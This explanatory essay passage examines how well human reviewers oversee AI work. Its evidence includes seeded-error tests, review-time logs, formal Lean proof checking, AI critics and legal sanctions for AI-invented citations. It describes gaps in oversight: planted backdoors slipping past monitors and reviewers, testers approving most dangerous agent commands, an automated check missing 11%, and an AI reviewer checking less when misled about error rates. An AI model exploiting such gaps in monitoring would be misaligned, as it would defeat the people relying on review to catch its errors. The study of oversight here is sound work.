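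But the screeners did better on planted threats than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean someone would find 90% of real threats. The researchers also had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles. Some high scorers may just have been more willing to flag a bag.

The same method could show whether Ruth checks her 300 rejection letters. A colleague takes 20 correct drafts and changes one fact in each, such as saying that an applicant has no licence when there is one in the file. The colleague lists the altered letters, mixes them into the batch, and counts how many Ruth corrects. The colleague must remove any she misses before the batch is sent. The colleague should also look at any correct letters Ruth changed, since those are false alarms.

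Researchers have suggested similar tests for people who supervise AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test of whether an approver notices an incorrect proposal, which the system blocks before it can take effect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends planting flaws, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout the work of AI companies' internal agents. The company would then count how many flaws get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers.

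Testing the monitoring software and the human reviewers together matters because the reviewers mostly see what the software flags. If the software flags half of the flaws and the reviewers catch 90% of those, the company catches only 45% overall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that outsiders have tested the software, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the reviewers.

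### How far to trust a score

Suppose Ruth catches 18 of the 20 planted errors. Her measured catch rate is 90%, but 20 is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 70% to 97%. If the AI system made 50 real errors, a reviewer who catches 70% would miss 15, and one who catches 97% would miss one or two. If she caught 180 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

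Software engineers test their tests in the same way, by planting faults in a design and counting how many the tests detect. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in one part of a cryptographic design, new tests found 13 of 50 planted faults that the existing tests had missed, or 26%, with a Wilson confidence interval of 16% to 40%. Anyone who publishes a reviewer's catch rate should also report the counts and an interval.

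Comparing one reviewer with another takes even more planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see about 100 planted threats before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which took 214 threats on average. The number rose as the screeners improved and their scores bunched near the top. An office that reviews 300 letters a month could hardly plant 200 errors among them. It could combine the results of a team, but it would then learn little about any one person.

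A larger sample doesn't help if the seeded errors are too easy. Beck's online workers would have scored respectably on a test containing only swapped digits, although they missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. An employer who wants an inspector to do well has a reason to choose easy errors, so it is better if an outsider chooses them, preferably from errors the system has made.

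Reviewers may also recognise which errors were planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional screeners rated 600 images with planted threats and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. A screener who has learned to spot such images could score well without being good at finding real threats.

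The effect seems to be small, at least at that airport. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave the same images to 83 other screeners. Threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through another object were not. They estimate that without the odd angles the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. It is unclear whether this applies to text. A false sentence that a colleague adds to an AI system's draft might stand out by its style, though the colleague could ask the same system to write it.

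Planting errors also changes how carefully people check. Airports plant fake threats partly to keep screeners alert, since real ones are so rare. Ruth's score would measure how well she checks when she knows that somebody is planting errors, and she might become less careful if the tests stopped.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Time records take much less effort to use than seeded errors, and they can show that someone did not check. For example, in a lawsuit that began in 2023, patients allege that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the patients' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These figures come from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

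If the figure is right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 requests. That average could include some careful reviews, but not many. Even if the doctors had ignored 99% of the requests, they would have had only two minutes for each of the rest. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports a further allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. A person who did nothing else for 22 eight-hour days would have less than 11 seconds per claim.

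InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports Cigna's position that PXDX is a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". The company also called ProPublica's article misleading and said that the lawsuits misunderstand the process. Its description may well be fair. If PXDX only compares a treatment's code with a list of approved diagnoses, the people who wrote the list made most of the decisions in advance. That would be an argument that individual review was unnecessary, but it would not show that the doctors had carried one out.

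No court appears to have ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. Cigna won a partial victory early in the California case, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to argue that they should represent a wider class of patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

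A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone checked the output than a very short one is that they didn't, because the logged time can be the same whether the reviewer was comparing a letter with a file or was away from the desk. Even paying attention may not be enough. Beck's online workers spent almost exactly as long on the wrong figures as on the correct ones.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model in which the chance of finding an error in a draft within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, the chance is 15% in 48 seconds, the time Paul spent on each letter, and 86% in ten minutes. The formula assumes that the reviewer searches steadily and in the right place. Paul did not, so his chance was probably lower.

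In the model, shorter reviews aren't always worse. In Lijo's example, an error takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and wastes ten hours if nobody does. It is then worth spending about 12 minutes on each draft when one in ten is wrong, but only about 50 seconds when one in a hundred is. A manager who sees review times fall after an AI upgrade can't tell from the times alone whether the reviewers have adjusted sensibly or given up.

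Reviewers who overrate the system will look especially efficient. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer instead of a person. When told that the system drafting the briefs made a tenth as many errors as it did, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true error rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. The misinformed reviewer would have looked better in a time log, though people may behave differently.

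### What else the records can show

A record of which sources a reviewer opened has the same limits as a time log. If an error is visible only in the applicant's file and the reviewer never opened that file, the reviewer can't have checked for it. Opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, but the record takes little effort to keep and would expose Paul.

Reasons in the reviewer's own words can be better evidence, depending on what they contain. "Reviewed and appropriate" could apply to any letter in the batch, whereas "The licence on page four expired in March" suggests that someone looked at page four, particularly if the AI's draft didn't mention the date. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists reasons for rejection as evidence of real oversight. Reasons for approval are at least as important, since a reviewer who approves everything never has to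 explain a rejection. But an AI system can also write a specific and convincing reason in seconds, which weakens this kind of evidence. There seem to be no experiments on whether written reasons or records of opened sources identify the reviewers who catch more errors.

Reviewers' confidence is poor evidence that they checked the output well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy. If an organisation had asked its staff whether the display improved their checking, they would probably have said yes.

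The most informative of these records is a judgement that the reviewer made before seeing the AI's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how often reviewers record one and how often it differs from the AI's. Suppose Ruth reads each file and notes "reject" or "interview" before the AI's draft appears, and her note differs from the draft in 15 cases. If she then adopts the AI's answer in all 15, her judgement made no difference to who was rejected. If she keeps her own answer in ten and the files support her, she has caught ten real errors, and the time stamps show that she recorded those answers before the draft appeared.

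Such a record also shows whether she can do the task without help. But keeping one takes nearly as long as doing the work herself, and she could fill it in with hasty guesses or another AI system's answers. This kind of record is also much harder to use when the output is a 60-page report instead of a choice between two answers. Ruth could hardly write her own version of the report first, although she could work out a few key figures before reading it.

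## Can a person direct AI work they cannot follow?

A supervisor may be unable to follow AI work because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult. Ruth could read a 60-page report if her employer gave her a day, but she could not read all the software that five agents write in a week. If she can't read code, more time won't help. In either case, she can still direct the work if she has another way to find its errors. Mathematics sometimes offers a nearly perfect one, but in most other work the substitutes for reading miss many errors.

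### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a function connected to the prime numbers equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

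Nobody had to. Every step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program called the kernel tests each one. People only had to make sure that Lean had checked the right thing in the right way. The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions that the proof had met:

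1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people tried this and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved.
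4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, all accepted it, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

A Lean author can also declare a statement an axiom, which assumes it without proof, so a faulty proof could assume what it was supposed to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, so Claude helped to check a proof that Claude had helped to find. The checks don't rely on Claude's opinion of the proof, because Sutherland used it to run checking programs that other people could also run.

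The part left for people was short. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the rest prove it.

Even a short statement can be wrong, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, states Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The two lines look right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would accept no proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because an AI system might prove the easy version and a hurried reader would see only that Lean had accepted a proof.

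Other formal statements are so long that they are also hard for a person to check. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the list. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem from them.

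### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did. If OpenAI had put the faulty argument into Lean, the kernel would have rejected it.

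Three out of 722 is low, but it counts only the fatal errors that someone found within a day, so it isn't an error rate. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, partly to repair proofs and correct statements, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company spokesperson welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and described the corrections as part of an iterative process. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

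OpenAI therefore left much of the checking to its readers. That can work in research, where other specialists want to know whether a result is true and nobody has to act on it the same day, but it would work much less well for 722 loan decisions.

The phrase "comes with Lean code" can also be as uninformative as a signature. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with such code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that the code existed could easily think it did. The writer of the post had no reason to expect the papers to fail the remaining checks, but nobody had yet carried them out systematically.

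### Specifications, tests and samples

A proof checker can replace reading a proof because mathematicians can say exactly what they want proved. Some software can be specified almost as exactly. According to Lean's website, programmers at Amazon's cloud business use Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They write a model of how Cedar should behave, prove that the model is secure, and then check that the model and the program customers use agree when run on the same inputs. The proof covers only the model, so confidence in the program itself also depends on those tests.

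Most AI work has no formal statement to check it against. Nobody can write "this rejection is fair" in Lean, so supervisors usually have to rely on tests of particular cases, which find only what somebody thought to test. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes 163 lines of code written by an agent that had passed the automated tests and been approved by a developer. A further review found two serious faults, including a list of permitted tools that left out five common ones. This is a single case, but it shows how code can run correctly and still do the wrong thing.

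A specification, a written description of what the output must do, helps most when the necessary knowledge isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted one bug in each of several short programs and asked AI models to find it. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. When recognising the bug took knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the program. One program estimated a rate by the wrong method, but in all five runs the AI reviewer instead flagged an assumption about sorting and reported that the program was correct.

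A person who knew which method the business used could have prevented that with one sentence. That sentence would have shaped the work and given a reviewer something to check it against. Each experiment used only five programs, so the percentages mean little outside them. But Beck's online workers also did worst on errors that took specialist knowledge to recognise.

Random samples are useful when an agent produces many similar items that a person can judge one at a time. If Ruth inspects 300 records out of 100,000 and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the records are wrong. Sampling is nearly useless for a long argument in which every step matters. A single wrong sign was enough to invalidate three of OpenAI's manuscripts, and if one line in a 10,000-line proof is wrong, Ruth has a 3% chance of seeing it by reading 300 random lines.

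### A second AI as critic

An AI critic's main advantage over a human one is that it can read everything. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that if it was correct, the paper's core data were basically wrong.

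Some of the scientists then had trouble checking the critic. One thought the critic was right but had not read all the code, and so could not rule out that the missing step was elsewhere in it. Another used Claude Code to confirm an AI reviewer's point. Using a critic means the supervisor has to check a second AI system's work, but this is a smaller problem, because confirming that a particular file contains a particular mistake takes much less work than searching a thousand files for any mistake. This advantage disappears when the critic reports nothing, because the supervisor then has no particular claim to check.

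The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had an AI system review papers alongside the human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured opinion, but the researchers also inserted errors into published papers, and the review system caught more of them than the underlying model did by itself. The system's weaknesses included misreading some equations and struggling to tell major problems from minor ones. The second weakness matters a lot to a supervisor who is short of time, because they would have to read through all the objections to find the serious ones.

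Programmers act on AI criticism less often than on human criticism. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones. The low adoption rate may mean that the AI suggestions were poor or that developers ignored good ones, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Human reviewers also went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when an AI had written the code than when a person had, which could reflect more careful checking or code that needed more explaining.

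An AI critic may also narrow what people notice. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from an AI-written critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but one would expect them to cluster like this if the critique had anchored everyone who read it.

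### Do people check better with AI help?

A critic is only useful if people do better with it than without it, and preferably better than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The participants guessed first, then questioned an AI model for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and the researchers had chosen questions so that its answer was correct on exactly three out of four.

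Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time. A possible bonus of £6 made no significant difference, just as a bonus had not helped Beck's workers.

The model's own answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model had given them the correct answer outright during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its responses, or both. By that count, skilful questioning exposed about a fifth of the errors.

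Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. The models dated from 2023, and current ones probably contradict themselves less often, which would make the most successful strategy harder to use. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had produced more encouraging results, and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

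People did improve accuracy in a Google DeepMind experiment that gave them a narrower job. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and online workers judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right about 87.7% of them, and individual workers averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised the share of correct judgments across the whole set to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see evidence the AI had collected.

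People who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. In a later round, more practiced raters from the same pool no longer benefited from the search results and quotations, and seeing the full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate.

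This division of labour works only if the AI tends to be less confident where it makes mistakes. No person looked at the sentences the AI was confident about, including any it got wrong. The task was also one that an ordinary person could do with a search engine, so the result is little evidence that the same workers could have checked a protein design or a proof.

### Approving what an agent does

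Some coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, which gives the user many chances to stop a mistake. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An override rate of 3% doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. So Anthropic commissioned a test with a seeded error. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would have run if they approved it.)

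The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic built blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The two sets of results can be combined, because Anthropic reports that the testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated check raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers did little to make up for the check's misses, catching only 6 of 116, or about 5%.

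These testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they were probably less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product, and it reports no false-alarm rate for the automated check in this test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, finds the comparison convincing but notes that the check still let 11% of the commands through.

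A tester who stopped to read the dangerous command could presumably have recognised it, so this doesn't show that the commands were too difficult to follow. The problem was the number of requests, which leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". An agent can overwhelm a supervisor with output even if the supervisor could understand each piece on its own.

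The same users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for approval, and they reject 39% of plans. A plan comes before the work, is short enough to read, and covers things the user has opinions about. So users probably shape the work at that stage, even if they seldom check individual commands.

Experienced users seem to shift their attention in a similar way. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of judging every step, or they may just be giving the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more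 often.

One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to reading each review himself. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, since a mistake in a review would affect someone else. But we can't tell from this how many errors he catches in the sessions he only checks in on.

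### Is it enough to set the goal and the tests?

One view is that people direct AI work sufficiently if they set its goals and the tests it must pass before anyone uses it. People have long delegated this way. A couple who hire a builder don't need to understand the wiring if an independent electrician tests it. According to Lean, the mathematics library Tau Ceti works the same way. Humans choose what to work on, AI systems write and review the code, and Lean checks the proofs.

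The opposing view is that a supervisor who cannot judge the result directs in name only. The judges in *Adlman* reasoned somewhat like this when they took the lawyer's lack of expertise as a sign that the tax advice came from the accountants. A supervisor who doesn't understand the work may also set a goal so general that almost any result would meet it, and then accept whatever comes back.

The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample to the second view. Mathematicians could check it thoroughly without following the argument, though they did need to understand the statement being proved and why the checking programs could be trusted. Understanding the proof is a separate achievement, which the Lean and Mathlib communities said they were still looking forward to.

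The first view holds only to the extent that the tests can reveal faults. Suppose Ruth, who can't read code, has an agent write a program to screen applications. She collects 200 old applications that experienced colleagues have decided carefully, keeps them from the agent, and runs the program on them. She will probably find out if the program often misreads licences, but not if it rejects everyone with a foreign address and none of the 200 applicants has one. Her direction is real for the faults her tests could expose, and she could extend it by adding kinds of applications she had overlooked.

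If she had also let the agent write the tests and had only noted that they all passed, she would have had no idea what a failure would look like. A second AI or a colleague who reads code could improve the tests, but somebody would still have to decide whether they covered what the employer cared about.

Sometimes a supervisor can't understand the work and has no usable way to test it. A manager might ask an AI system for a ten-year forecast of staffing needs, receive 80 pages of statistics she can't assess, and be told by another AI system that the methods are sound. She shaped the work a little by choosing the question. But the forecast can't be properly tested for years, and if she signs it now, the second view accurately describes her checking.

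## How can an oversight requirement produce real checking?

The weakest way to require oversight is to make someone sign for the AI's work and punish them if it is wrong. US judges have used this approach with lawyers since June 2023, when a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers ought to be easy to deter, because they know they are responsible for what they sign, they can lose the right to practise, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists.

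In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), three federal appeals judges on the Ninth Circuit explained that lawyers who sign a filing confirm they have reviewed it and must read every authority it cites. Any violation occurs when they sign and file, so it makes no difference whether the error came from an AI system, a junior colleague or the lawyers themselves.

The case concerned a California immigration firm where law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments. Mike Sethi signed the briefs, and a colleague, William Rounds, argued the case in court. Both later admitted that they "do not normally vet citations". The firm said it banned AI and required the writers to check their own citations, but nobody seems to have tested whether they did. Two of the cited cases did not exist, and the government's lawyers didn't point this out in their reply.

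The judges fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months. Much of the penalty was for what they did afterwards, when they blamed typing errors and Rounds told the judges that nobody had used AI. The judges wrote that they might have imposed a lighter penalty if the two had admitted the AI use and apologised.

For two years, lawyers at the firm must also swear in every filing that the signer has personally reviewed it and that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority. This oath covers less than the duty the judges had just described, because a case can exist without supporting the argument. The judges warned that misdescribed cases are harder to notice than invented ones and may do more harm in the long run. Florida adopted a similar requirement in May 2026. Filings there must verify that the authorities "exist and are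 accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A program can do much of that checking without anyone reading the cases.

### What 2,184 cases show about deterrence

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People without lawyers account for 885 of the US entries. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 (about 17 a month) and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026 (about 39 a month).

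In February 2026 the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem of lawyers filing unchecked AI-generated text was "getting worse—not better" (Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). The court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any such text, but decided that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. The programmer Simon Willison had thought the publicity around the 2023 case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake (Willison, 2025).

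These figures show that penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations, but penalties may still have some effect. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. If that number grew faster than the number of cases involving invented citations, the average lawyer may have become more careful. Judges and opponents have probably also become better at spotting invented citations. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations. To measure deterrence, someone would have to check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a well-known penalty.

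The count also misses most failures to check. A lawyer who files an unread AI draft in which every citation happens to be correct has broken the same duty, but will not appear in the database. Lee (2026) similarly warns that the collection in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* does not establish how often different groups make errors. Lawyers or law firms account for 18 of the 100 entries.

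However, deterrence is probably weak. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes five hours. The median payment in the US entries that record one is $3,000. If the lawyer thinks there is a 2% chance that the brief contains an invented case and somebody notices, the expected cost of not checking is $60. A suspension would cost far more, but Vaquill counted professional sanctions in only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. A lawyer who is confident that the draft is correct also sees no reason to fear a penalty of any size.

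Requiring a signature backed by penalties is still worthwhile, because it gives the victims of an error someone to hold responsible. But the signers have to work out for themselves how to check the work, and researchers have tested several ways to help them.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI.

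The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer on the ten samples where the AI was wrong. The group without AI saw the same samples with no suggestion.

| Experiment | Told about AI errors | Told nothing about errors | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 13% if told "20% wrong", 20% if told "80% correct" | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 online participants) | 15–19% | 24–35% | Not tested |
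| 3 (243 online participants) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

From their first experiment, Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the AI's errors than its accuracy, but the difference between those two wordings was not statistically significant. A general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but when they repeated it in the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was on.

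After the AI was turned off, the warned group in the third experiment still made errors on 15% of such samples, compared with 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never had AI help. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning kept people from learning the AI's mistake. They may be right, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

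Across all 60 samples in the third experiment, participants with AI help got about 6% wrong, and those without it got about 3% wrong. The AI alone would have got 17% wrong, so the assisted participants corrected most of its mistakes, but they would have done better without its suggestions.

More than 80% of them said they had noticed errors, and on average they guessed that the AI was wrong about 20% of the time, which is close to the actual rate. They seem to have understood the risk in general without recognising it in the sample in front of them. This is a problem for rules that only require reviewers to be aware of automation bias.

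A warning is very easy to add, and in the first experiment it didn't make people less accurate on samples where the AI was right. The main danger is that an employer will display one and do nothing else.

### Explaining the AI's answer

Explanations meant to show reviewers where the AI went wrong have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations helped and others in which they made people rely on the AI even more. One reason may be that a fluent explanation sounds much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

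In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suggest when explanations might help. Across five experiments, 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes with a simulated AI's help. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was and how hard the explanation was to use. The researchers argue that explanations often fail because they don't reduce the effort of checking the answer enough.

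A paragraph on why an applicant is unsuitable is probably of little use to Ruth. A link to the page of the file that shows the expired licence would be much better, because she can check it herself. The Google DeepMind experiment on AI-written sentences supports this, since quotations from sources were safer to show people than the AI's reasoning and verdict. But a link also draws her attention to one page, and the error may be on another.

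### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer anchors reviewers' judgment, they can avoid this by deciding before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach with 199 people who had to choose ingredient swaps that would lower a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others had to ask for the AI's answer or wait for it. People were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong with these designs than with designs that simply displayed its suggestion and an explanation. But they least liked the designs that worked best, which gives software companies a reason not to offer them.

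Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can make people stubborn as well as independent. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Having reviewers decide first is therefore worthwhile only if they are better than the AI at spotting the errors that matter.

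The larger drawback is the time it takes, because the reviewer does most of the work unaided. An employer could limit that time by requiring unaided work on only a random tenth of the cases, but that wouldn't protect the people whose cases are in the other nine tenths.

### Paying people to find errors

Bonuses for accuracy did not help the online workers who checked emissions figures in *Bias in the Loop*, or the people who questioned an AI about law and medicine in Recchia and colleagues' study. Pay did affect over-reliance in one of the maze experiments. Perhaps money helps when more effort would reveal the error, as in a maze, but does little for someone who doesn't know the emissions reporting rules.

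Courts offer a different kind of reward for checking, because a lawyer's opponent has a reason to look for mistakes. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An opponent with that much to gain may read a brief more carefully than the writer's colleagues would.

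But opponents don't always check. In a Minnesota case, a judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which turned out not to exist, the ABA Journal reports. In a Mississippi fee dispute, lawyers on both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Steptoe. Most AI work also has no opponent. If a file note wrongly says that an applicant had no licence, only the applicant would gain from finding the error, and the applicant never sees the note.

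An employer could pay reviewers for each error they find, though there seems to be no good experiment on this with AI output. If Ruth earned £20 for every draft she rejected, she would reject more correct ones too. Paying only for confirmed errors would reduce these false alarms, but someone would have to confirm the errors. Reviewers who expect one error in 200 letters would also earn very little, so the employer might have to pay them for finding planted errors as well.

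### Giving reviewers less to review

Reviewers probably check better when they have fewer items, and the research on complacency among people with several tasks supports this. Testers of Claude Code also caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than at the start. But more time doesn't guarantee better checking. Participants in Recchia's study had no time limit and still missed most of the AI's errors.

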